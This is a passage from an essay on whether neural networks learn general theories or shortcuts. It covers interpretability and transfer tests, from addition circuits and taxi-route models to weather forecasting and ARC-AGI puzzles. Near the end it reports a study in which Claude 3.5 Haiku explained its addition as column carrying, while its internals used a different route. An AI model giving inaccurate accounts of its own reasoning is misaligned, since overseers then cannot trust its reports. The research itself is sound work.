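They traced the addition to 28 units in a single layer, about 0.2% of that layer's main units. Switching these off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 included all the units that mattered most for months and weekdays, and all but one of those for hours. This small group of units contributes to sums, months, weekdays and hours, as one state for "Wien" contributed to ten sentences in the toy language. It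 is about as clear a case of Davies's common cause as anyone has found in an ordinary language model.

Queloz and Beckmann overstate the case when they call the adder "truly general and reliable". On questions about times no more than one full cycle ahead, the model got 97% of the hours and 92% of the weekdays right, but only 82% of the months. Most of its mistakes were on questions that ran past the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. Many of the mistakes arose after the addition. When the model got a question about months wrong, moving its internal state into an ordinary sum still produced the correct total 63% of the time. For "twenty months after October", it might reach 30 but fail to convert that to June.

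Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the model turns the total back into a month. It might subtract 12, or it might just have learned to match 13 with January, 14 with February and so on. In the second case, it would have a theory of addition and a small look-up table for the calendar.

A structure inside a network that matches the subject explains an answer only if the network uses it to produce that answer. The circle of months matches the calendar perfectly, but the model does not use it when adding. The circle reappears only in later layers, when the answer has already begun to emerge. A researcher who had found only the circle might have concluded that the model uses it to understand months.

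### When heuristics add up to a theory

The bag of heuristics and the adder were found in nearly the same model, so the two accounts can't be as different as they sound. Part of the difference is in how they describe the same units. A unit that responds when a total is even is a heuristic by Nikankin and colleagues' standard, but it is also part of Feucht and colleagues' circle of 2. Feucht and colleagues found two such units. When they switched off both, the model gave less probability to the right answer and more to the neighbouring numbers, which are odd when the answer is even.

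The two groups also examined different parts of the process. Nikankin and colleagues covered four operations and sixteen layers, and they regard circles as only part of a more complicated mechanism. Feucht and colleagues covered addition in one layer. They switched off the rest of that layer but left the later layers running, so the adder may depend on heuristics in those later layers to turn its total into an answer.

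One of Nanda's circles isn't much of a theory by itself, since it barely distinguishes the right answer from its neighbours. When Claude added 36 and 59, it likewise combined an estimate of the sum with its last digit, and neither was enough alone. If every part of a theory had to be reliable by itself, even Nanda's network wouldn't have a theory, so it seems better to look at how the parts are related.

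Nanda's five circles all follow the same formula, with a different step in each, and adding their scores gives the right answer for practically every pair. The ranges in Nikankin's model are more piecemeal. A unit that covers results from 150 to 180 doesn't help with results from 1,150 to 1,180. If each unit covered 30 numbers, the model would need 34 units for results up to 1,000 and 334 for results up to 10,000. Covering the same results takes far fewer circles. Circles of 2, 5 and 10 distinguish the numbers from 0 to 9, adding circles of 20, 50 and 100 extends this to 99, and each further digit needs only three more. By Wilkenfeld's standard, a model that adds with circles understands addition better, at least if it can use them accurately.

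A rule about even numbers applies to all of them, including 226. If a unit that generally responds to even numbers ignores some of them, it looks more like the result of many separate lessons than of one principle. Even so, the bag of heuristics is very different from a list of memorized sums. About half a million pairs of whole numbers have a sum of at most 1,000, and each unit that Nikankin and colleagues classified responds to a pattern that covers many of those pairs.

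So heuristics can amount to a theory if they follow a common scheme and together determine the right answer in cases that none of them was learned from. Nanda's network meets this standard within its tiny subject. The 28 units come close for modest sums but may need the other units for large ones. When Feucht and colleagues switched those others off, most of the loss in accuracy came from sums of two large numbers. The bag of heuristics as a whole falls short, but how far short depends on how many of them turn out to be parts of circles.

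### A diagnosis and a film review

Outside arithmetic, researchers usually have no formula to compare a circuit with, but they can still test whether a network's answer depends on what should determine it. Queloz and Beckmann describe two such experiments, which gave opposite results.

In the first, from 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked it which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's first choice was visual disturbances, and its second was protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question hadn't mentioned.

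The model could have linked the words in the question directly to "visual disturbances", since they often appear together in medical texts. To find out whether it had, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the model's calculations. Most units in a language model respond to a mixture of unrelated things, but the second network's units, called features, were rarely active and each tended to stand for one concept. They could then calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones. The main route ran from the symptoms to features for pre-eclampsia, and from there to visual disturbances. The model also had features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system.

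When researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's first choice of question changed to one about decreased appetite, which fits the bile disorder. This kind of result counts under Woodward's test because changing the diagnosis changed the question in the right direction while the patient's symptoms stayed the same.

This result comes from one case, and the second network only approximates the model. The model can also combine a route through an intermediate concept with a shortcut. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it uses one route from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin.

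The experiment also doesn't show that the model understands why pre-eclampsia disturbs vision. A student who had memorised the symptoms of each disease could take the same two steps, from symptoms to disease and from disease to further symptoms. A doctor also knows that pre-eclampsia damages blood vessels, which is how it can affect the liver, the kidneys and the eyes. Skow would say that the student knows why the patient has the symptoms without understanding why. But the student still knows more than a chicken-sexer, because her answers depend on a cause that the symptoms share.

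In the second experiment, also from 2025, Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. It did so reliably, but partly by using actors' names, because some names appeared mostly in positive reviews and others mostly in negative ones. Certain attention heads, the components that pass information between words, used the name to push the model towards a judgement before it had processed the whole review. Replacing the name with one from the opposite group often reversed the judgement.

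An actor's name is a poor guide to a reviewer's opinion because it works only while the same names keep appearing with the same opinions. Both models gave good answers on familiar cases, and only an intervention showed that one model's answer depended on the disease and the other's on a coincidence in the data. The second intervention only changed the text, so anyone could have made it without looking inside the model. Looking inside is most useful when nobody has guessed what the shortcut is.

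### What small models show about large ones

Nanda's network has a little over 200,000 weights, and Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion. The leading models of 2026 are much larger. Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics in models with about six to 70 billion weights, so their result isn't limited to one model size. Feucht and colleagues say they can't assume the 28-unit adder exists outside the model they studied, although other researchers have found that other models also represent numbers as similar circles.

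Queloz and Beckmann, writing in September 2026, consider two reasons to doubt that findings from smaller models carry over to large ones. Large models have more room to memorise, and nobody can work out everything that happens inside them. On the first point, they cite evidence that larger models tend to generalise better, and give several possible reasons. Extra weights give training more ways out of a poor solution. Simple solutions also take up a larger share of the possible weight settings in a larger model. And a large model can keep circuits for rare tasks, while a small one has to use its capacity for common tasks.

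These are reasons to expect theories in large models, but they don't show that a particular large model has one for a particular task. Queloz and Beckmann accept this, but argue that if a small network can form a general procedure, a large one should be able to as well. That seems right, but the same argument applies to shortcuts, since if GPT-2 can learn to judge films by their actors, a larger model can too.

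The latest models also differ from those in the arithmetic experiments in how they reach an answer, which may matter more than size. The earlier models had to answer at once, without writing anything down. The latest ones often write out many steps first, and can check a step or go back and try another. In an experiment described by Queloz and Beckmann, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) found that the reasoning of a model trained to work this way consisted of a small set of moves, such as planning, checking and backtracking. They also found that an earlier version of the model, without this training, already contained the patterns of activity for each move. A simple program that chose the next move and adjusted the earlier version's activity to match closed most of the gap between the two versions.

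This suggests that circuits for single steps still matter in models that reason at length, but that success also depends on using them in the right order. Studying a model's addition circuit alone would not show whether the model gets the right answers. A model with a perfect addition circuit could still add when it should subtract, and one with a poor circuit could get every sum right by writing out the digits and carrying, as children do.

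In reply to the second reason for doubt, Queloz and Beckmann say that researchers can find out how a model does one kind of task without a complete account of the model. Lindsey and colleagues didn't have to explain all of Claude 3.5 Haiku to show that its advice depended on pre-eclampsia. Companies increasingly publish such evidence when they release a model. Where there is none, Queloz and Beckmann recommend testing the model on cases that are new in a challenging way, and checking that its answers change when a relevant detail changes and stay the same when only the wording changes.

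## Whether success survives a change in the task

Changing the task doesn't require access to a network's weights, so outsiders can use this kind of test on closed commercial models. The test is informative only if a solver with a theory would respond to the change differently from a solver without one.

### Building a transfer test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that adds three-digit numbers has learned a procedure for addition or a collection of shortcuts. She could start by leaving some combinations out of the training data, such as every sum in which the first number has a 7 in the tens place and the second has an 8. Each digit would still appear in the same position in other training sums, so if the network fails on 374 + 185, it can't be because either digit was missing from the training data.

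She could also extend the range to six-digit numbers. Adding each column and carrying would still work, but shortcuts based on the size of familiar results would no longer help.

Changing the rule is a more demanding test. In base eight, a column carries when it reaches eight instead of ten, so 27 + 35 makes 64 (7 and 5 make twelve, which is one eight and four). A solver that still carries at ten will answer 62, so the wrong answer shows which rule it used. The sum 21 + 34 makes 55 under both rules, so it can't show whether the solver has switched, but a solver that gets it wrong has probably misunderstood the question.

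New cases are often harder too, so a drop in accuracy may not mean that the solver lacks the right procedure. A solver that uses the right procedure but slips on 2% of columns will get about 94% of three-digit sums right (0.98³) but only 67% of twenty-digit sums (0.98²⁰). One remedy is to compare the solver being tested with one known to use the right procedure, after adding slips to the known solver's work at the same rate.

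The researcher also has to make sure that the network hasn't already seen the test questions. This is easy for sums, because there are about 8 × 10²³ pairs of twelve-digit numbers, and the training text almost certainly doesn't contain the pairs she picks at random. For questions in words, she can write new ones after training, keep them private, and compare the network's score on them with its score on published questions of equal difficulty. This doesn't help if the developer has trained the network on thousands of similar questions, because the network then already knows that kind of question.

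Success on a changed task is evidence only against explanations under which the solver would have failed. The pigeons that transferred what they had learned about striped discs, for example, might just have ignored one feature. A solver that fails may still have the right theory. It may have lost its place while applying the theory, or unreliable mechanisms may have outweighed it, as in the models that failed to balance brackets.

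### A taxi model that fails on detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan. The training data gave each ride as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as north or south-west, and included no map. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with the street lengths slightly altered, and a third from random routes.

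All three networks did well on familiar measures. Their first choice of turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. The shortest-route network found the shortest route for 97% of the origin and destination pairs it was tested on, none of which were in its training data.

Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show how little a high rate of legal moves can mean. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random knows nothing about the position. But each column can have 1,001 different heights, and only one of them is full, so the share of positions with no full column is

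(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

The program therefore makes a legal move at least 99% of the time.

A stricter test compares two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Any directions possible after one should also be possible after the other. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. Vafa and colleagues also generated 6,400 routes with the random-walk network and drew a street map from them. It included a street labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's own error rate, and this map looked much more like Manhattan.

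In the last test, the researchers forced the taxi to take detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route network's rides were valid. That fell to 66% when the chance of a detour was 1%, and to 6% when it was 10%. Detours affected the random-walk network much less. 93% of its rides were valid when half its turns were replaced, and 51% when three-quarters were.

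The drop to 66% is worse than it looks, because the shortest-route training rides average about 38 turns, and a ride of that length has a 68% chance (0.99³⁸) of meeting no detour. The network had learned to drive well along the kinds of route it had seen, but it seems to have failed on nearly every ride with even one detour.

### An accurate map and a driver who gets lost

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk network was very far from learning the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and reported that its map is accurate. They found a distinct pattern of activity for each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, the pattern identified the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time.

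This alone would not have settled much, because Vafa and colleagues had already been able to read the taxi's position from the network. Beckmann and colleagues therefore tested whether the network used the pattern. They took a taxi one move from its destination and changed the network's internal state from h to

h + 1.5u(new) − 1.5u(old)

where u(old) is the pattern for the taxi's actual intersection and u(new) is the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. If the network uses its map, it should now choose the turn that reaches the destination from the new place. It did so in 93% of 200 trials. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of trials when the researchers used patterns for random intersections. They could also predict from the network's state which intersection each legal turn would lead to, and were right for 89% of turns at intersections they hadn't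 used to fit the prediction.

On their account, the network fails because it loses track of where the taxi is. It has to fit about 4,500 patterns into a small part of its internal space, so many of them overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak and the noise is strong, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only there. Many of these mix-ups between intersections are harmless, because the patterns that overlap most tend to belong to intersections with the same legal turns.

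The slips become more serious late in long rides. Training rides typically started nine moves from the destination, but the test rides used to reconstruct the map typically started 32 moves away. States at least 60 turns into a ride and still at least 20 moves from the destination made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of test rides, but accounted for 57% of the failures. This weakens Vafa and colleagues' control, which matched the number of errors but scattered them at random, whereas the network's errors cluster where the driving is hardest.

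The test with two routes to the same place has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and the network located the taxi at the correct shared intersection for all of them, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. So the test was partly measuring the length of the journey. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already tried to avoid this by choosing pairs that didn't require planning over longer distances than in training.

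As a further check, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn. The share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on detours rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, but the researchers had to tell the network where the taxi was, and it still failed on more than a quarter of the detour rides.

The defence also applies only to the random-walk network. The same standard was met at 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained on altered street lengths. Vafa and colleagues had read the position correctly in both about nine times out of ten, perhaps because busy intersections supply most of the cases. Whatever explains the gap, neither network seems to have a good map of the whole city, and the performance of both collapses after a few detours. The detour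 test ranked the three networks correctly, but it was a mistake to conclude from the random-walk network's failures that its map was wrong.

A network can also have a map without being able to follow it reliably. Beckmann and colleagues found a component of their network that represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the network reached only 23% of destinations 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94%.

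A map of this kind lists streets without explaining why they run as they do, and a missing street can't be worked out from it. But as an account of routes, it is closer to a theory. Manhattan has fewer than 10,000 stretches of street in this data and about 21 million pairs of origin and destination, so each stretch contributes to many routes, as each word in Evans's toy language contributes to ten sentences. This result supports the account of understanding as sound circuitry, but Beckmann and Queloz also proposed that account, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the work.

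### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it hadn't been trained on. The researchers then asked whether the network could only predict orbits, as Kepler could, or had also learned something like Newton's mechanics, which explains why the planets move as they do.

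Their test, which they call an inductive bias probe, starts from a small set of examples. Many different rules fit any such set, so a learner has to favour some over others, and its choices show what it treats as important. In Newtonian mechanics, what happens next depends only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers made up 100 small sets of data in which the answers depended only on these quantities, trained the network a little further on each set, and looked at its answers in new cases. If the network had been using Newtonian mechanics, it should have given nearly the same answer for two orbits in nearly the same state. Instead it often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

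They also trained it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its star. A computer program then searched for a short formula that fitted the network's predictions. On five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all of them strange. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

where F is the force and m₁ is the planet's mass. This formula doesn't mention distance, so it would make the pull of a star the same on a near planet as on a far one. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had piecemeal heuristics instead of one law.

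Changing a network's weights to find out what it has learned may destroy what it has learned. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the experiment without changing the weights, and predicted the force from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, these predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After the extra training that Vafa and colleagues had used, the correlation was 0.05. Every star in the extra training data had the same mass, and Internò and colleagues found that the training had weakened the network's information about speed and distance.

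This shows that we can't use the 2025 result to determine what the network contained before the probe, but not that the network had Newton's law. The formula that Internò and colleagues recovered includes the inverse square of the distance, but adds it to a leftover expression instead of multiplying it by the two masses. They also showed only that the force can be read from the network, not that the network uses it to predict orbits. The original test also has some merit, because a student who lost her grasp of gravity during her first exercise on forces wouldn't seem to have understood it well.

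### Getting a network to find the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, instead changed the original training. The 2025 network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. Each token covered a strip of space about two million kilometres wide, and the network started training with no information about which strips were next to each other. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small random errors to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its own mistakes.

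With these changes, a network given 100 past positions predicted orbits well, but it did so as Kepler did, from the shape of the ellipse. The dimensions of each ellipse could be read almost perfectly from the network's internal activity, and the force only roughly. When Liu and colleagues gave it only the last two positions, the force could be read almost perfectly and the dimensions less accurately.

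The reason is that two positions aren't enough to fit an ellipse, but they are enough to calculate the next position if the force is known. With the star at the centre, a good approximation for short steps is

next = 2 × current − previous − (GM × Δt² / r³) × current

where M is the star's mass, r is the planet's distance from it and Δt is the time between positions. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the star. In Liu and colleagues' simulations GM is 1 and Δt is 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

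The Kepler-like network made better predictions, because using many past positions protects it against errors in any one of them. As with LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the system that most people would call less deep scored higher. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Newton-like network would do better in situations very different from its training, but they didn't test this.

A network given only two of a planet's positions would probably do badly if the star's mass changed. All the simulated stars had the same mass. If an experimenter doubled it, the network couldn't detect the change, because the same two positions are possible around either star. A network with a longer record could in principle detect that the planet was turning more sharply. The short memory made the network calculate a force, but it also removed the evidence needed to detect a change in that force.

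### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather forecasting is a more practical test of the same kind. Conventional forecasts come from computer models that solve the equations of motion for air and water. Newer neural networks learn from decades of past weather, usually using ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physical model. They often forecast ordinary weather at least as well as the conventional models do. But a network may have learned only how storms of familiar strength behave, while the equations apply to storms of any strength.

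In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this by training two versions of a network called FourCastNet. They trained one on all the weather from 1979 to 2015, and the other on the same data without tropical cyclones in categories 3 to 5, the strongest. Both forecast global weather about equally well, but the version that had seen only weaker cyclones couldn't accurately forecast later category 5 storms. The comparison controls well for how hard those storms are to forecast, because the fully trained version had to forecast them too.

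Other versions were trained on data that left out strong cyclones only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They still showed some skill with category 5 storms there. The network could apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another, though it couldn't extend what it had learned about weak storms to strong ones.

A later paper by Sun and colleagues on Dubai's record rainfall of April 2024 helps explain this. The rain was about twice the heaviest in the training data for that region, yet a network called GraphCast predicted it eight days ahead. The researchers found that it had probably learned from similar and heavier storms elsewhere, which they call translocation. The storm was outside the range of the region's training data but within the range of the global data, where only the combination of that much rain with that place was new. A test can therefore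 fall inside or outside the training range depending on how one describes the training data.

Other studies also found weaknesses with rare events. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reported that a leading physical model beat several networks at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that a network called Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical cyclones between 2020 and 2024 better overall than physical models did, but did poorly on the few cyclones that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

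Newer networks have done better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) used 178 tropical cyclones to test three networks that give a range of possible forecasts with probabilities. The two versions adapted for everyday forecasting improved on a leading physics-based system by a larger proportion near cyclones than over the whole globe, so their good average scores don't come only from calm weather.

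Nobody removed the strong storms from these networks' training, so this doesn't directly answer Sun and colleagues. The networks' forecasts also suggest that the old weakness may remain. The two networks were trained first on ERA5 and then on sharper data from a physical model. The storms they forecast still followed ERA5 in strength, but the relation between wind and pressure in those storms matched the sharper data. The networks seem to have learned something general about how cyclones work while staying close to the range of strengths they learned first. Repeating the 2025 experiment with these networks would show whether they can forecast storms beyond that range.

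### Puzzles with a new rule each time

In all these cases, the network had done most of its learning before the test began. In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that measure how well a solver can learn during the test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a rule turns the first grid into the second, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Different puzzles have different rules, so remembering the answer to one helps little with the next.

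ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games in which players aren't told what the controls do or how to win. People can solve all the games. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so a system that presses buttons until something works scores very low.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best score by a leading AI model at release was 0.50%. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The foundation doesn't publish the games used for these scores, which reduces the risk of leaked answers. But developers could still have trained their models on similar games, and the scores don't show how much of the rise came from that.

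The 62.7% score is the fair one for comparison because it comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. This suggests that much of the shortfall on the standard harness came from losing track of the game rather than failing to work out its rules. The taxi network had a similar problem with its accurate map.

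It is harder to say whether a high score shows that the model has a theory of each game, because a solver can also succeed by trying many possibilities. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had the language model GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, then selected among them by checking which reproduced the example grids. This solved about half of a public set of puzzles. If just one program in a thousand is right, the chance that 8,000 independent attempts include at least one right program is

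1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9997

A model that proposes the wrong rule 999 times out of a thousand could still score very well if something else checks its proposals.

But the program that survives the check is a short rule that also determines the answer for new grids. Whatever one thinks of the model that proposed it, the rule is not a look-up table. Scientists also find theories by considering many possibilities and rejecting most of them, and Khalifa's standard for good understanding includes comparing rivals. So a solver can search for an answer and still end up with a theory. The important difference is between finding a rule and finding a sequence of moves that happens to win.

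ARC-AGI-3's scoring limits trial and error in the game, but a model can still try many ideas in its written reasoning before it acts. A better test of whether the model has worked out the rules would be to let it master a game, then change one rule, such as which button opens a door. If it had worked them out, it should need only a few actions to find the change, and should then play the rest of the game as well as before. If it had only found a winning sequence of moves, it would have to search for a new one.

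## Whether a solver can state and teach the rule it uses

We could find out whether a player has worked out a game's rules by asking her to state them, instead of by changing the game. Several of the abilities that Hills lists are abilities to pass this kind of test. The test is easy to run and works on any solver that uses language. But it is useful only if the solver's explanation is true, and people are often wrong about how they reached their own answers.

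### Mistaken reports

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had 81 students memorise a list of word pairs. They had chosen some of the pairs to bring a particular word to mind later. A student who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, should be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight of these pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word, on average from 10% to 20%. Nisbett and Wilson then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

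Some of these reasons may have been true. If 20 in 100 students say "Tide" after learning the word pair, and 10 in 100 say it without learning the pair, about half of the 20 would have said it anyway, perhaps because their mothers used it. Even for the others, the pair presumably worked only because they already knew the brand. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people in their experiments may often have been right that something else mattered more. But Woodward's test is about what makes a difference, and the students failed to notice that the word pair did.

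When Nisbett and Wilson asked students directly whether the word pairs had affected their answers, about a third said yes. These reports weren't accurate either. For each word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by an estimate of how many the pair had influenced. Suppose that 8 of 40 students say "Tide" after learning the pair, and 4 of 40 say it without. The pair then influenced about four students, and if two report an influence, the ratio is 50%. Across the eight words, the ratio ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words, nobody reported the influence the pair had, and for others, far more students reported an influence than the pair was estimated to have affected.

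People make similar mistakes about how they solved a problem. In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one of the cords moving as he walked around the room. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when he pressed them. A professor of psychology said he had imagined monkeys swinging from trees. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found didn't help. They all credited the twirling and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

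Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their own answers by judging what would plausibly cause them, using the same general theories they would apply to anybody else, rather than by observing their own thinking. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in which 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, where a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the effect. Students whose version left it out predicted almost the same thing when they saw it afterwards, so an outsider could have guessed what the first group reported.

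### When people do know their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. In their best-known experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, and none of them mentioned its position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that this tests whether people know what caused a decision, not whether they are aware of the deciding itself. That objection may defend introspection, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to learn a solver's rule by asking. The shoppers' choices depended on position, so they would have had to mention it to state their rule.

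*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) gives a better reason for optimism. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. The options differed in nine features, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted each person's choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Many people had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

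Morris and colleagues also showed the choices to other people and paid them for accurately working out how the choosers had decided. These observers were less accurate than the choosers. Unlike the readers of *Rabbit, Run*, the choosers seem to have known something that an outsider couldn't infer. They knew less about their method, though. Their reports of using a particular shortcut, such as going by the single most important feature, were only weakly related to whether their choices fitted it.

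The two sets of results are compatible. People could see the features of the homes and were deliberately weighing them, whereas people naming a detergent weren't thinking about the moon. People seem able to report what they deliberately considered. They are much worse at reporting influences they weren't looking for, and only modestly good at describing how they used the features to choose.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

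People also overestimate how much they could explain. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil taught people to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before.

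Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so the illusion isn't just general overconfidence. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possible reason, which is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, nearly everyone knows how to close a zip, but far fewer people could explain that the slider brings the two rows of teeth together at an angle, so that each tooth slips into the gap between two on the other side.

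*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments in which people who tried to explain one thing also lowered their ratings of how well they understood things they hadn't explained. After struggling to explain a zip, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. The drop in their rating for zips is usually interpreted as a sign that they found particular gaps in what they know about zips, but some of it is a general loss of confidence, so its size is a poor measure of what they discovered. The written explanations are better evidence than either rating, because another person can check them against a zip.

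### Two ways to add 36 and 59

A language model learns to explain things from text that people wrote, so its reports might also describe what would be plausible and not what happened. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. As Queloz and Beckmann recount, the model gave the right answer, 95, and when asked how it had got there, it described the method that children learn at school:

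1. Add the ones. 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1.
2. Add the tens and the carried 1. 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so write 9 in front of the 5.

Inside the network, though, one pathway estimated the sum at about 92 while another found its last digit, and neither of them carried anything.

The two procedures are hard to tell apart from a single answer, even a wrong one. A child who forgets to carry gets 85. A network whose estimate slips to 89 also gets 85, the closest number ending in 5. But the network could also get 105, if its estimate were 101, and forgetting to carry never makes a sum too high. The child should also get 31 + 48 right, because there is nothing to carry, while the network could still be wrong by ten. A researcher who couldn't look inside the network could therefore test its explanation by collecting its mistakes on many sums.

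An adult who works out 36 + 59 by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1 can usually say so. Morris and colleagues give the steps of mental arithmetic as an example of something people experience consciously and can report. Claude's explanation, like the students' remarks about Tide, is what anyone would expect to hear, in this case from someone who had just added two numbers.

The explanation still has value, because it describes a correct method and the model can give it for sums it has never seen. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the model can both do the sum and explain how to do it, but that the two abilities aren't integrated, as they usually are in people. A teacher who hears a pupil describe carrying correctly has good reason to expect that the pupil carries. The same description from a language model is evidence of what it knows about addition, but weak evidence of how it adds. It would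 be better evidence if the model wrote out the columns and the carried 1 before answering, because the answer could then depend on what it had written.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the gap between explaining and doing undermines most tests of these models. An exam can include only a few questions about a concept, which is enough for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will define it wrongly and write haikus with the same mistake, so one question is enough to reveal the misunderstanding.

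To make this exact, Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

if f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

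Keystone questions are chosen so that a person who answers them all correctly must have the right concept. A model may interpret the concept in a way no person would, so it could answer them all correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

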